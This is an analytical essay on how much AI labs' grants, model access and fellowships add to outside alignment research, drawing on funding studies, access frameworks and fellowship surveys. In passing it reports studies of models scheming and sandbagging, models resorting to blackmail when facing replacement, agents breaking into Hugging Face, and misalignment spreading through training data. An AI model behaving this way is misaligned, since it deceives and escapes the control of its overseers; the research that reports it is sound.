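Those 12 are unlikely to be a fair sample of the 60. OpenAI's money only let UK AISI go further down a list it had already vetted, so the money paid for the projects nearest the bottom. The top projects can be far more valuable than the bottom ones, because a few projects often account for much of a field's progress.

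Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 60 projects. The best is worth 60 units, the second 30, the third 20 and so on, so that the project ranked n is worth 60/n. Together they are worth about 281 units, and the last 12 are worth about 13. If OpenAI paid for those 12, it would have paid for a fifth of the projects but less than 5% of the value, about as much as three average projects.

This assumes that the reviewers ranked the projects correctly. If they couldn't tell good proposals from bad ones, the last 12 would be worth as much as any other 12, about 56 units. Expert reviewers probably did better than chance, but they were judging work in mathematics, economics, learning theory and cognitive science, and OpenAI says that nobody yet knows which approaches to alignment will last. An estimate near the midpoint of the two figures seems reasonable, which is 35 units, or between seven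 and eight average projects.

A marginal project could also be better than its rank suggests. A funder who already supports ten projects on one method may learn more from an unusual proposal in eleventh place than from another version of the same idea. OpenAI says it wanted to support work that would still matter if today's dominant methods fail. If reviewers preferred familiar approaches, that kind of work would be more common near the cut-off than at the top. The list of grantees doesn't show which projects were near the cut-off.

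The other new partners brought in about £6.4 million at the same time as OpenAI's £5.6 million, so UK AISI was clearly able to attract money. Coefficient Giving could have covered OpenAI's contribution with less than a twentieth of its 2025 technical safety budget. But the fund left 41 of its 101 shortlisted proposals unfunded. Some may not have been good enough, but supporting all 41 at the average cost would have taken about £18 million. UK AISI would have had less reason to leave so many out if other funders had been eager to support every respectable proposal.

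The fund's later history also suggests that replacement money was limited. UK AISI announced that applications for another round would open in the summer of 2026, but by August its page *The Alignment Project* stated that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely that year. The institute did expect to run other academic grant programmes. A lack of interest can hardly explain the change of plans, since the first round had drawn more than 800 applications from 42 countries.

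Without a second round, researchers just below the cut-off could not improve their proposals and reapply a few months later. The 12 or so projects that OpenAI's money added would therefore have been less likely to find replacement funding quickly, so the contribution was worth more than it would have been in an annual programme. The lack of a second round also means that OpenAI's grant has not so far helped to establish a regular source of funding. The best evidence would be what happened to the unfunded applicants, who could serve as a comparison group for estimating the fund's effect.

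### Two studies of science funding

In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) measured what happens to researchers who narrowly miss a grant. They studied people who applied between 1980 and 2000 for standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency that funds medical research. NIH reviewers score each application, and the agency mostly funds the best-scoring ones first until the money runs out. Applicants just above the cut-off are very similar to those just below it, but most of those above it get a grant, so a later difference in their output is probably due to the money. Because NIH sometimes funds applications out of order, Jacob and Lefgren used the cut-off to predict who would get a grant and based their comparison on the prediction.

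An NIH grant worth about $1.7 million led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Jacob and Lefgren argue that the effect was small because research funding is competitive, so someone who loses an NIH grant moves to another source of money.

Ina Ganguli (2017) found something very different in *Saving Soviet Science*. State funding for research collapsed with the Soviet Union, and the financier George Soros funded emergency grants of $500 for about 28,000 scientists. To qualify, a scientist needed three recent articles in leading journals, so Ganguli could compare scientists who just met this requirement with those who just missed it. For scientists near the threshold, the grants more than doubled publications. They also made scientists more likely to stay in research, and the effects lasted for years.

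At $500 each, all 28,000 grants cost about $14 million, slightly more than eight of the NIH grants in the American study. Doubling a low number of publications may still add very few papers per person, but the small grants are far better value for money.

The main reason is that the researchers had different options without the grant. An American professor who missed the cut-off usually still had a job, a laboratory and the chance to apply elsewhere. In the formula, a and f were high, and even g was not very low. A Soviet physicist in 1993 had almost nobody else to ask for money, and he might have had to drive a taxi or emigrate to support his family. A few hundred dollars could keep him doing the research he had trained for years to do.

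The NIH result doesn't show that grants are nearly useless, because Jacob and Lefgren measured only the effect on the applicant. If a losing applicant got money from a second funder, someone else had to go without it. An NIH grant to the winner left that money available for the other person, whose extra papers belong in m but don't appear in the 7%. The 7% is also a share of all the applicant's publications. If the proposed project would have produced only five of them, one additional paper is a much larger share of the project's output.

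Another difference, perhaps the most important, is that a scientist who fails to get an alignment grant can continue to publish as much as before on other subjects. The first grantees of The Alignment Project include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. Without the grant, they might publish almost as many papers but none on alignment, so a study that counted all their publications would miss the grant's effect on alignment work.

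So neither study fits alignment research as a whole. Established organisations such as Redwood and Resolution are now more like the NIH applicants, because at least one large funder knows them and can act quickly. Professors from other fields resemble the NIH applicants in their job security, but their alignment research may depend on a single grant. Researchers with no university post and no reputation among funders are most like the Soviet scientists. Unlike them, though, those who can write code could probably earn a good living outside research, and a lab might hire them.

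In 2023, the field as a whole was closer to the Soviet case, with few funders and the largest one moving slowly. By 2026 it had moved much closer to the American one. Lab grants to outsiders probably add less per dollar now than they did in 2023, as long as the other funders stay.

### Philanthropy and the price of AI shares

Other funders may not stay if AI labs lose their value, because much of the expected new philanthropic money would come from shares in those labs.

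According to Smith, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI, then expected in late 2026, would create about $370 billion of philanthropic assets. Berger estimates that if the owners gave away a tenth of that each year, they would give around $40 billion, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Fortune (2026) cites a lower estimate of roughly $300 billion in new philanthropic wealth over several years.

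Most of that money will go to other causes. Fortune's example is a campaign for farm animals that raised $2.3 million. Its organisers held dinners at AI companies to interest employees in animal welfare. But if only 1% of $40 billion went to technical AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, two and a half times what Coefficient Giving spent on it in 2025. Resolution hopes to raise money from this source, and says the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's listing may bring an "enormous influx" of capital.

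Stan (2026) warns in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that the money for it will rise and fall with the value of the companies under scrutiny. For example, OpenAI brought in Redwood to analyse how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Redwood's largest known grant comes from a charity that expects to grow with AI wealth.

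Stan's description is too strong for the money spent so far. Most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving and its predecessors have given away came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune began with Facebook. In 2025, other donors supplied a little over $200 million of the more than $1 billion given. Berger also rejects the idea that his charity is the "Anthropic Foundation", and says he has basically no idea how much Anthropic's shareholders will give, since each will decide individually.

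But the ties are older than the planned listings. When Anthropic announced its first large investment round in 2021, it named Tallinn, Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the investors. All three have since paid for safety research outside the labs, directly or through their charities. They had other wealth, so they could keep funding this research if Anthropic failed, but they would be poorer.

Funders can change their budgets based on money they expect but haven't received. In 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its planned spending on GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, mainly, it said, because it expected more future giving from Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) and other donors. That money is for global health, but a funder who spends more on alignment for the same reason would have to cut back later if the donations didn't arrive.

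This dependence complicates a, because the chance of a replacement depends on why the lab stopped paying. If OpenAI ended its grants because its policy changed, other funders would have as much money as before and could take over many of the projects. If it ended them because AI companies had lost most of their value, those funders would be short of money too. In the first worked example of the formula, lowering a from 0.8 to 0.2 raised D from 4.9 to 6.1. A lab's support would therefore be worth more in a crash, when the lab would also find it hardest to keep paying.

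Researchers would then be in a similar position to the Soviet scientists, who lost their funding all at once because nearly all of it came from one source. Governments are the best protection against this, since their budgets depend much less on the price of AI shares. The British, Canadian and Australian public bodies behind The Alignment Project could keep paying after a crash, though UK AISI's decision about the second round shows that government programmes can stop for other reasons.

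Donations should not count as lab support merely because the money came from lab shares. An Anthropic employee who sells shares and funds a theorist is spending her own money, and she could do so even if Anthropic gave outsiders nothing. An estimate of what labs' support adds should treat her as another possible funder, whose money makes Anthropic's own grants easier to replace as long as its shares hold their value. Her donation does belong in an estimate of what the existence of AI companies does for alignment research, but that estimate would also have to count the risks those companies create.

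## What can a lab give that money cannot buy?

Coefficient Giving could have covered OpenAI's contribution to The Alignment Project with a small part of its budget, but only OpenAI can let researchers retrain an unreleased OpenAI model or search its training data. When a project depends on this kind of access, f in the formula (the fraction of the work that a researcher would have produced with replacement support) can be low even if other funders are rich and eager to help.

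Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, looked at the access that safety researchers had used and asked some of them what they lacked. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort the access that labs could give outside testers into three levels. Testers with black-box access can only send prompts and read the answers. Those with grey-box access can also see part of the model's internal workings and retrain it on their own data, and those with white-box access have full access to the model. Their paper is about testing for dangerous capabilities, but alignment researchers use the same kinds of access.

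### From prompts to training records

Researchers can study how a public model behaves just by prompting it, for example to see whether it flatters users or gives in when they insist on something false. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager in 2023 that plenty of easy, useful work of this kind remained.

Rare behaviour is harder to measure with prompts. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its answers, and a researcher wants to estimate p with a typical relative error of e, she needs about

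n = 1 / (p · e²)

answers. For behaviour that occurs once in a thousand answers and an error of 10%, that is 100,000 answers. At an invented price of one cent each, they would cost $1,000, which is the whole of a typical credit grant. She could sometimes avoid this expense if the lab showed her the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word. She could then calculate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to turn up. This works best for short answers that she can specify in advance.

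Early access lets outsiders look for faults that a developer could still fix before release, but they need enough time to find them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the appropriate minimum for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week in 2025. They argue that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat those that failed.

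Even a long testing period before release may start too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound because labs use their models internally before selling them. Researchers who want to know when a bad tendency first appeared also need copies of the model from different stages of training.

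Versions without safety filters help show whether good behaviour comes from the model or from the safeguards around it. Labs train models to refuse some requests, and often add separate classifiers that block dangerous prompts or answers. When a public model doesn't do something harmful, an outsider may not know whether it was unable to, refused, or was blocked. Labs can help testers find out by letting them switch off the classifiers or use a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse.

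Researchers need fine-tuning, or training a finished model further, to study what training does. Thinking Machines Lab suggests several such questions to its applicants, including when training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations, and whether early signs can predict that a model will learn to score well without doing what its developers intended. Researchers can't answer these questions by prompting, because they have to change the model and compare it with the original. Almost three quarters of the alignment papers that Bucknall and Trager examined used some form of fine-tuning.

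Access to a model's internals lets researchers investigate whether its outputs match its internal computations. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in the activations that accompany false statements. They can also switch off part of the model and see how its behaviour changes. These methods may reveal sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and other behaviour that prompts are unlikely to trigger.

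According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model by January 2026. Labs worry that outsiders could steal or reconstruct the weights. But labs could let researchers run approved experiments on the labs' own computers, and a researcher can train a probe on activations without seeing them.

Finally, a lab can tell researchers how it trained a model, which they need to know to explain why the model behaves as it does. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who explained a model's behaviour on the assumption that its developer had trained it with RLHF. After publication, several credible sources told the author that this was wrong, which invalidated the explanations but not the observations. Similarly, Anthropic concluded that its models' bad behaviour came mostly from pretraining. Outsiders could have discovered by prompting Claude that it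 sometimes resorted to blackmail, but they would have struggled to trace the cause without knowing what its training included.

These kinds of access are often more useful together. An evaluator with a week to work can't make much use of a thousand pages about training data, and even complete training data may not reveal a fault that is easy to find in the activations. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose three packages. The first combines black-box access with basic information and at least 20 business days. The second adds fine-tuning, output probabilities and more detail about the company's own tests, and the third adds white-box access and extensive records. They think labs could safely offer the second package now. They relied on public information, so they may not have known about all the access some labs had already given.

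### What researchers lacked in 2023

Bucknall and Trager collected 66 safety papers published between 2020 and April 2023 and recorded how the researchers had reached the models they studied.

| How researchers reached the model | Alignment papers | Evaluation papers | Interpretability papers | Robustness papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own organisation built it | 11 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| Through an API | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
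| As an open model | 8 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| By several of these routes | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

None of the 19 alignment papers used an API, so credits for a lab's API would have paid for none of that research. But APIs offered less then than they do now. The sample also over-represents research done inside labs, because Bucknall and Trager began with papers from five AI organisations and added papers that cited them. Of the 18 papers by academics, ten used only open models and one used a model built by the researchers' own organisation.

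Published papers can't show which projects researchers abandoned, so Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven of them, all academics, said that whether they pursued a project often depended on access. One recalled that their lab had "settled on other projects to avoid the limitations". Eight of the 12 complained that they knew too little about the models they studied.

Researchers who can't get access often switch to another project. The loss is the difference in value between the project they dropped and the one they did instead. It could be small for a researcher with plenty of good ideas. It would be large if the dropped project concerned a serious fault that occurs only in the most advanced models, and no one inside the labs was looking for it.

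### What the credit programmes provide

The labs' open programmes mostly give researchers more use of models that they could already reach.

| Programme | Sum per project | What it covers | When applications are decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program | $1,000, rarely more | Prompting public Claude models | Monthly |
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 | Public OpenAI models | Every three months |
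| Thinking Machines Lab's safety grants | Up to $50,000 | Training open-weight models | Within a week of the September 2026 deadline |

Anthropic lets only a very small number of partners test its models before release. Researchers can ask to use some retired models at the normal price. This is useful because nobody can repeat an experiment on a model that its developer has withdrawn. Bucknall and Trager had recommended that labs keep old versions available for this reason.

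OpenAI encourages early-career researchers to apply for its credits. It reviews applications quarterly, and credits can take four weeks to arrive after a decision, so someone who has just missed a review could wait about four months. The credits expire after a year. OpenAI also invites research into how its models work "mechanistically", but the credits can support this only in part, because prompting doesn't show what happens inside a model. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* leaves out that topic and adds others, such as the economic effects of AI.

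Thinking Machines Lab offers up to 50 times as much money per project and a kind of access that suits more alignment questions. Its *Safety Research Grants* also promises up to six months of support with regular check-ins, and says that reviewers will favour methods that are easy to reproduce and apply elsewhere. The company gives smaller grants for other subjects, and its *Tinker* puts the minimum research grant at $5,000.

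The terms of Thinking Machines Lab's safety grants make them less flexible than cash. Under the *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), researchers may use the credits only for the project they proposed, and lose any left unused after 12 months. The company does not pay university overheads, so academics whose university insists on them must find the money elsewhere or withdraw. It also excludes government employees, except those at accredited academic institutions, and attaches conditions to publication.

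Any donor could replace the credits with money. A charity that gave a researcher $1,000 to spend on Claude would let her run the same experiments as $1,000 in credits from Anthropic's programme. The lab's one advantage is that running the model presumably costs it less than the price it charges, so it can supply $1,000 of use for less than $1,000. This lowers c, the value of what its resources would otherwise have achieved.

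Under the formula, a lab can add much more by giving access than by giving credits. This example uses invented numbers and ignores freed money and the lab's costs. A project is worth 10 units, there is a 90% chance that another funder would step in, and the researcher could do 30% of the work without any support. If the project needs only credits, another funder could fully replace the lab's support (f = 1), so the lab adds 0.7 units. If the project needs access, and money alone would let the researcher do only 40% of the work (f = 0.4), the lab adds 6.1 units.

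Labs have reasons to limit outsiders' access. Charnock and colleagues point out that staff must supervise outsiders and protect the company's secrets, and that those with the necessary experience may be too busy. Employees can more easily trust an outsider they already know, so personal connections sometimes help researchers get access that money can't buy. For example, Anthropic lets its employees' close collaborators request an exemption from its usage rules, but other researchers with credits can't get one.

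### Ryan Greenblatt at Anthropic

In 2024 Anthropic took on Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research as a contractor so that he could use its models as an employee would. This gave him far deeper access than any credit programme offers. He was studying scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people who oversee it, and wanted to show that it could arise fairly naturally in Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had already released.

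Greenblatt said he had by then done almost all of the project at Redwood. He expected the access to let him redo some experiments better and more simply, and add others that excited him. He also expected help from Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, mainly from Evan Hubinger and Carson Denison.

The basic demonstration therefore came before the access. The study Redwood and Anthropic published in December 2024 covered the model's behavior both when prompted and after further training. Outsiders could run the prompting experiments with an ordinary account, but the training experiments needed Anthropic's cooperation. The only Claude model the public could fine-tune was Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, and only in preview.

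The access probably did more to make the result convincing than to make it possible. If Greenblatt had published only experiments with prompts, sceptics could more easily have blamed the model's behaviour on its instructions. If the study would have been worth 60% as much without Anthropic's help, then Anthropic added 40% of its value, which is a lot for a company that joined when the project was nearly finished. The share would be smaller if readers had found the early experiments convincing enough.

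Anthropic's money played little part in this study. Greenblatt asked the company to pay him as little as possible, and it paid him less than it otherwise would have and gave him no shares. He would have preferred a token wage, and became a contractor only because that was the most convenient way to arrange access to the models. Redwood had already supported most of the research, so a funder who wanted more studies like this one would have had to fund organisations like Redwood and also persuade Anthropic to give outside researchers access to its models.

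Greenblatt thought other labs should try the same arrangement. Outside researchers could use a lab's models without giving up their independence, and labs might duplicate less of one another's work if more of that work took place in organisations that dealt with several labs. Critics doubted that the arrangement removed the conflict of interest, since researchers who hope for access have a reason to stay on good terms with the lab.

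This is one successful project by a researcher whom Anthropic's staff had reason to trust, so it is weak evidence of what an average applicant would achieve with the same access. Greenblatt no longer has that access. Other early examples were narrower. OpenAI let a small group of safety researchers (five to ten people, by one participant's estimate) use GPT-4 before its release, and in 2023 it let a few academics fine-tune the model.

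### Employee-like access for evaluators

Anthropic has since extended this kind of access to a whole team. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. It wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does and to publish their conclusions.

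CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. The restriction on architecture could matter for alignment research, since Bucknall and Trager say some valuable safety projects need those details.

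METR has the deepest of three planned tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations. One of them, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will get more information and more freedom to publish.

METR's access gives it information that it couldn't get from any donor or by studying any other model. Apollo Research argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. An outsider can't tell from a model's weights whether the company monitors all internal use of the model, or what staff do when the monitors raise an alarm.

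But METR's main task is to judge the risks of Anthropic's models and practices. A good new idea for training safer models would not be enough to qualify someone for this access. Alignment research benefits if METR finds a failure that others can then study, or if its reports lead Anthropic to fix one. Otherwise, the deepest access of 2026 mostly adds to risk assessment, and an estimate of alignment research should not count all of it.

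It is also unclear whether other labs will go as far. OpenAI said its November agreements with four outside assessors fulfilled its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz thought this plausible but worried that OpenAI was retreating from Altman's stronger promise. He hoped the company would treat the agreements as a step towards keeping that promise.

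### Open-weight models as a substitute

Researchers without access to a lab can download an open-weight model. They can prompt it as often as their computers allow, train it further, read its activations and change its weights, all without asking permission. Nobody can withdraw their copy. The main thing they may still lack is knowledge of how the model was trained, because developers often release the weights without the training data.

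In 2023, open models were a poor substitute for many purposes. Seven of the 12 researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed mentioned abilities that appear only in larger models. One said that the models their group could easily run were "completely inadequate" for some projects, and that the best public ones were borderline. Another gave the example of telling a model that x and y stand for certain words and then using x and y in their place as the conversation continues. GPT-4 could do this easily, but large open models struggled. The researcher doubted that it was worth studying how a model did something it could barely do.

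One academic could not use the largest open models because fine-tuning them was too expensive and complicated. Tinker is meant to solve this problem by having Thinking Machines Lab run the computers while the researcher designs the training. Open weights let researchers work on a model without getting access from a lab, but they still need money. A $50,000 grant can help such a project considerably, but another funder could supply it just as well.

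Open models are the best substitute for lab access when the question is about training in general. Researchers who want to know how a model learns to exploit a faulty reward can use any model that does so, and one they can inspect completely may be better than a more capable one they can only prompt. Most of the white-box methods that Charnock and colleagues recommend were first shown to work on open models. Outsiders can develop a method on these models and publish it, and labs can then apply it to their own systems.

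Outsiders who want to study behaviour that appears only in more capable models have to wait until open-weight models catch up. Suppose this takes nine months, and a finding about such models would be useful for three years after the first closed model reaches that level. Outsiders would then lose a quarter of the finding's value, or all of it if developers needed the answer before releasing the closed model. General benchmark scores are only a rough guide to this delay, because an open model may show the behaviour a researcher wants to study despite scoring worse overall, or lack it despite scoring nearly as well.

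Open models can't replace access to a closed model when the question is about that particular model. A researcher who shows that an open model sandbags has reason to suspect that Claude might too, but has to test Claude to find out. Greenblatt could perhaps have trained an open model in 2024 instead of Claude 3 Opus, but he would first have needed to find one that behaved the same way.

A lab that releases a strong open-weight model may therefore help outside researchers more than one with a generous credit scheme, even though lists of safety grants don't include the release. Thinking Machines Lab has done both, releasing the weights of its Inkling models shortly before it announced the grants. Any single release adds less if other companies publish similar models. Releases also carry a risk, because users can train away a model's safeguards as well as study them. Thinking Machines Lab lists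 safeguards that survive further training among the subjects it would like to fund.

### Where labs have no advantage

Much alignment research needs no special access. OpenAI has conceded that labs lack a comparative advantage in many kinds of inquiry, naming conceptual, theoretical and "blue-sky" research, which explores ideas without an immediate use. The fields it listed for The Alignment Project include computational complexity theory, economic theory and game theory, cognitive science, information theory and cryptography.

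In economics, a group can lack a comparative advantage in something it does very well. Suppose that in a year a lab's team could complete ten experiments on a frontier model or prove five useful theorems, while a university team could complete one experiment or prove four theorems. The lab's team is better at both, but it gives up two experiments for every theorem it proves, while the university team gives up only a quarter of an experiment. If each team does the work for which it gives up less, the lab's team runs experiments, the university team proves theorems, and together they produce ten experiments and four theorems. If they swap, they produce one experiment and five theorems.

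By this reasoning, OpenAI was right to pay outsiders for theory instead of moving its own engineers to it. But a university theorist needs little from OpenAI except money, so OpenAI's $7.5 million went largely to research that governments and charities could also fund. An outside researcher with a promising experiment on an unreleased model has far fewer alternatives, and the credit programmes of OpenAI and Anthropic do not give her access to such models.

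## Do lab fellowships add researchers to the field or move them into the labs?

Grants and credits pay for projects, but labs also hope that a fellowship will change what a person does afterwards. If a fellow would otherwise have stayed in an ordinary software job, safety research gains a researcher. If she would have gone to a university or a non-profit and the lab hires her instead, the fellowship may weaken outside research. Labs publish how many fellows they hire, but that number could be the same in both cases.

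### How the programmes work

For the first cohort of its fellowship, Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 people for six months from March 2025. Its staff had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year. Anthropic mainly wanted mid-career engineers and scientists who were interested in AI safety but unsure how to move into it, and it hoped every fellow would finish as first or joint first author of a paper. The fellowship now lasts four months, and several cohorts start each year.

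Applicants go through a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. They must be fluent in Python but don't need a PhD or any publications. Anthropic's posting for the May and July 2026 cohorts offered $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) puts total pay at a little over $65,000. With computing, a fellowship costs around $125,000, not counting mentors' time. If each of the more than 200 fellowships so far had cost that much, Anthropic would have spent at least $25 million, over three times what OpenAI gave to The Alignment Project. The true figure could be lower, since the early terms may have been less generous.

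Fellows get funding, but they mostly use the same open models and public APIs available to any outsider. Without the fellowship, they would struggle to get regular help from people like Jan Leike or Nicholas Carlini, who are both on Anthropic's list of possible mentors.

The OpenAI Safety Fellowship is similar. OpenAI's announcement mentions a stipend without giving the amount, but Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026) reports the same $3,850 a week and up to $15,000 a month for computing. Over almost 21 weeks, the stipend comes to about $80,000. OpenAI took applications from 6 April to 3 May and promised to notify successful applicants by 25 July. Applicants who passed the initial screening took technical tests and interviewed with mentors. The priority areas include oversight of AI agents and severe misuse, but also ethics and privacy, so some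 of the projects probably won't be alignment research. The fellows finish in February 2027, so it is too early to know what they will publish or where they will go afterwards.

### What Anthropic has published about its fellows

Anthropic's figures have changed as the programme has grown.

| Date | Fellows who produced research | Fellows who moved to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Over 80% wrote papers | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
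| June 2026 | Over 80% of the first cohort wrote papers | 25% to 50% received a full-time offer |
| Autumn 2026 | Over 65% published work | Over 35% joined |

The January posting attributed the 80% to "previous cohorts", but a later version, reproduced in the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, attributes it to only one of them. Recent fellows have had less time to publish, so the lower figure for autumn doesn't necessarily mean that fellows have become less productive. The hiring figures aren't directly comparable either, because some people turn down offers.

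If 35% of about 200 fellows joined Anthropic, that is around 70 people, or somewhat fewer if the 200 include fellows who haven't finished. This is a lot for a small field. In 2024 MATS estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers, though there are probably many more now.

Anthropic also says it has supported "many more" fellows to work on safety at other organisations, but it doesn't give a number or a breakdown by universities, governments and independent groups. Without these, its figures can't show whether the fellowship has increased or reduced outside research.

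The fellows have done some valuable work. One group gave 16 models from several developers control of email accounts at simulated companies, and found that models from every developer sometimes engaged in harmful behaviour such as blackmail when they faced replacement or conflicting goals. Another group discovered what it called subliminal learning. A model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Misaligned behaviour also spread this way, even after the researchers filtered the data, but only between models built on the same base model.

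Fellows also released tools for tracing the steps a model takes to reach an answer, which outside researchers can use on supported open models. These tools help outside research even if everyone who built them later joined Anthropic. Other projects helped the company more directly. For example, a method for blocking new jailbreaks based on only a few examples became an important part of Anthropic's safeguards.

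More than one programme can claim the same paper. Anthropic lists among its fellows' achievements a study in which AI agents found $4.6 million worth of weaknesses in smart contracts (programs that control money on a blockchain). In an early 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS's co-director Ryan Kidd called what appears to be the same study a MATS paper written with Anthropic. Both programmes may well have contributed, but adding their publication lists together would count the study twice.

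### Entry, movement and mentors' time

A fellowship can bring a new person into safety research, or it can move someone already in the field into a lab. It also takes time that the mentor would have spent on something else.

Suppose 20 people complete a fellowship. The lab hires eight, another eight work on safety in universities, non-profits or government, and four leave the field. The lab can report that it hired 40% of its fellows, but to tell whether outside research gained, we would also need to know what all 20 would have done without the fellowship.

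| | Mostly newcomers | Mostly people already in the field |
|---|---|---|
| In outside safety research without the fellowship | 3 | 14 |
| In outside safety research after the fellowship | 8 | 8 |
| Change in outside research | +5 | −6 |
| Change in the whole field, including the lab | +13 | +2 |

The field grows in both columns, but outside research grows only in the first. Anthropic meant its first cohort to resemble the newcomers. Later cohorts are probably somewhat closer to the other column, because a programme that accepts fewer than one applicant in 50 can easily fill its places with people who have already done safety research. Rumage notes that relevant experience improves an applicant's chances, although Anthropic doesn't require it.

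The last row assumes that the lab created eight new jobs. If it would have hired eight other safety researchers anyway, the gain depends on how much better the fellows are than those candidates and on what those candidates do instead. This applies Manheim's argument about Dr Light to the lab's hiring.

Outside groups can also replace some of the people they lose. Kidd says that many of the applicants MATS rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers who can't find better options. If he is right, a non-profit that loses a junior researcher to a lab can probably find another, though this takes some months and the replacement may not be as good. Losing someone who can lead a team is much worse, because few of the rejected applicants could take over.

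Mentors' time is scarce too. In a MATS survey of mentors from its winter 2023–24 programme, 95% said an additional scholar would have slowed progress on their own projects. Suppose a mentor gives a quarter of her working time to two fellows. Each hour a fellow works then takes an eighth of an hour of hers. During the fellowship, the arrangement reduces research output only if an hour of her work is worth more than eight of a fellow's. That could be true of an exceptional researcher with a beginner, but it is unlikely for most pairs, especially since fellows often work on their mentor's ideas. Any later career benefits would add to the case for mentoring.

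The time that staff spend mentoring in a lab's fellowship comes mostly out of the lab's own research. But staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also mentor for MATS, and some MATS mentors said they would otherwise have mentored in another programme. If Anthropic's fellowship takes up hours that its staff would have given to MATS, the loss to MATS offsets part of what the fellowship adds.

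### What MATS fellows would otherwise have done

MATS is a useful comparison because no lab runs it. It is also larger and older than the labs' fellowships. By early 2026, 446 people had taken part. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, and MATS made around 120 offers. According to cleverhack, it pays $1,250 a week, about a third of what Anthropic and OpenAI pay, and provides $2,000 a week for computing. It houses fellows in Berkeley and helps with housing in London.

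MATS still does not show what training would look like without labs. Many of its mentors work at labs, and cleverhack says the programme frequently leads to a job at one.

MATS is especially useful as evidence because it has asked participants what they would have done without it. At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, it asked its 63 scholars how they would most likely have spent those months. The most common answer, at 24%, was independent alignment research without a mentor, and another 13% said alignment research with one. Another 21% would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% would have taken classes.

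So about 37% would have been doing alignment research anyway, if nobody gave both of those answers. MATS could have improved or sped up their work, but it did not bring them into the field. The share of newcomers is harder to estimate, since someone who spends a winter taking classes may be preparing for a career in alignment. Each programme also becomes easier to replace as similar ones open. One scholar would have gone to the Astra Fellowship, a similar programme in Berkeley, or done PhD research if Astra hadn't existed either.

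The question covered only one winter, though, and the effect on a career could be smaller or larger. For example, a software engineer might have entered the field a year later without any help, while a student working alone might have given up for lack of a mentor.

### What the alumni surveys can show

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. Of the 72 who responded, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing independent alignment research. Only one was working on AI capabilities, though two others working on capabilities responded too late to be included in the statistics.

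Only 46% of the alumni replied to the survey that produced this 78%. Of about 157 alumni, 56 are known to have been doing alignment work. If nobody who ignored the survey was still in the field, the true share was 36%, and if all of them were, it was 90%. The true share was probably in the upper half of that range, because people also ignore surveys for reasons other than having left the field. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, and also put the share still in AI safety at around 80%. Using profiles avoids the problem of people not replying, but the figure is preliminary and involved a good deal of personal judgement about what counts as safety work.

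Even if the 80% figure is accurate, it measures how many people stayed in the field, not how many people MATS added to it. Someone who was already determined to work on alignment counts as a success whether or not the programme helped her.

The survey also asked about publications, and 78% of respondents said that theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" could mean a 10% chance or a 50% chance. In more specific answers, 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% said it had made the work much better.

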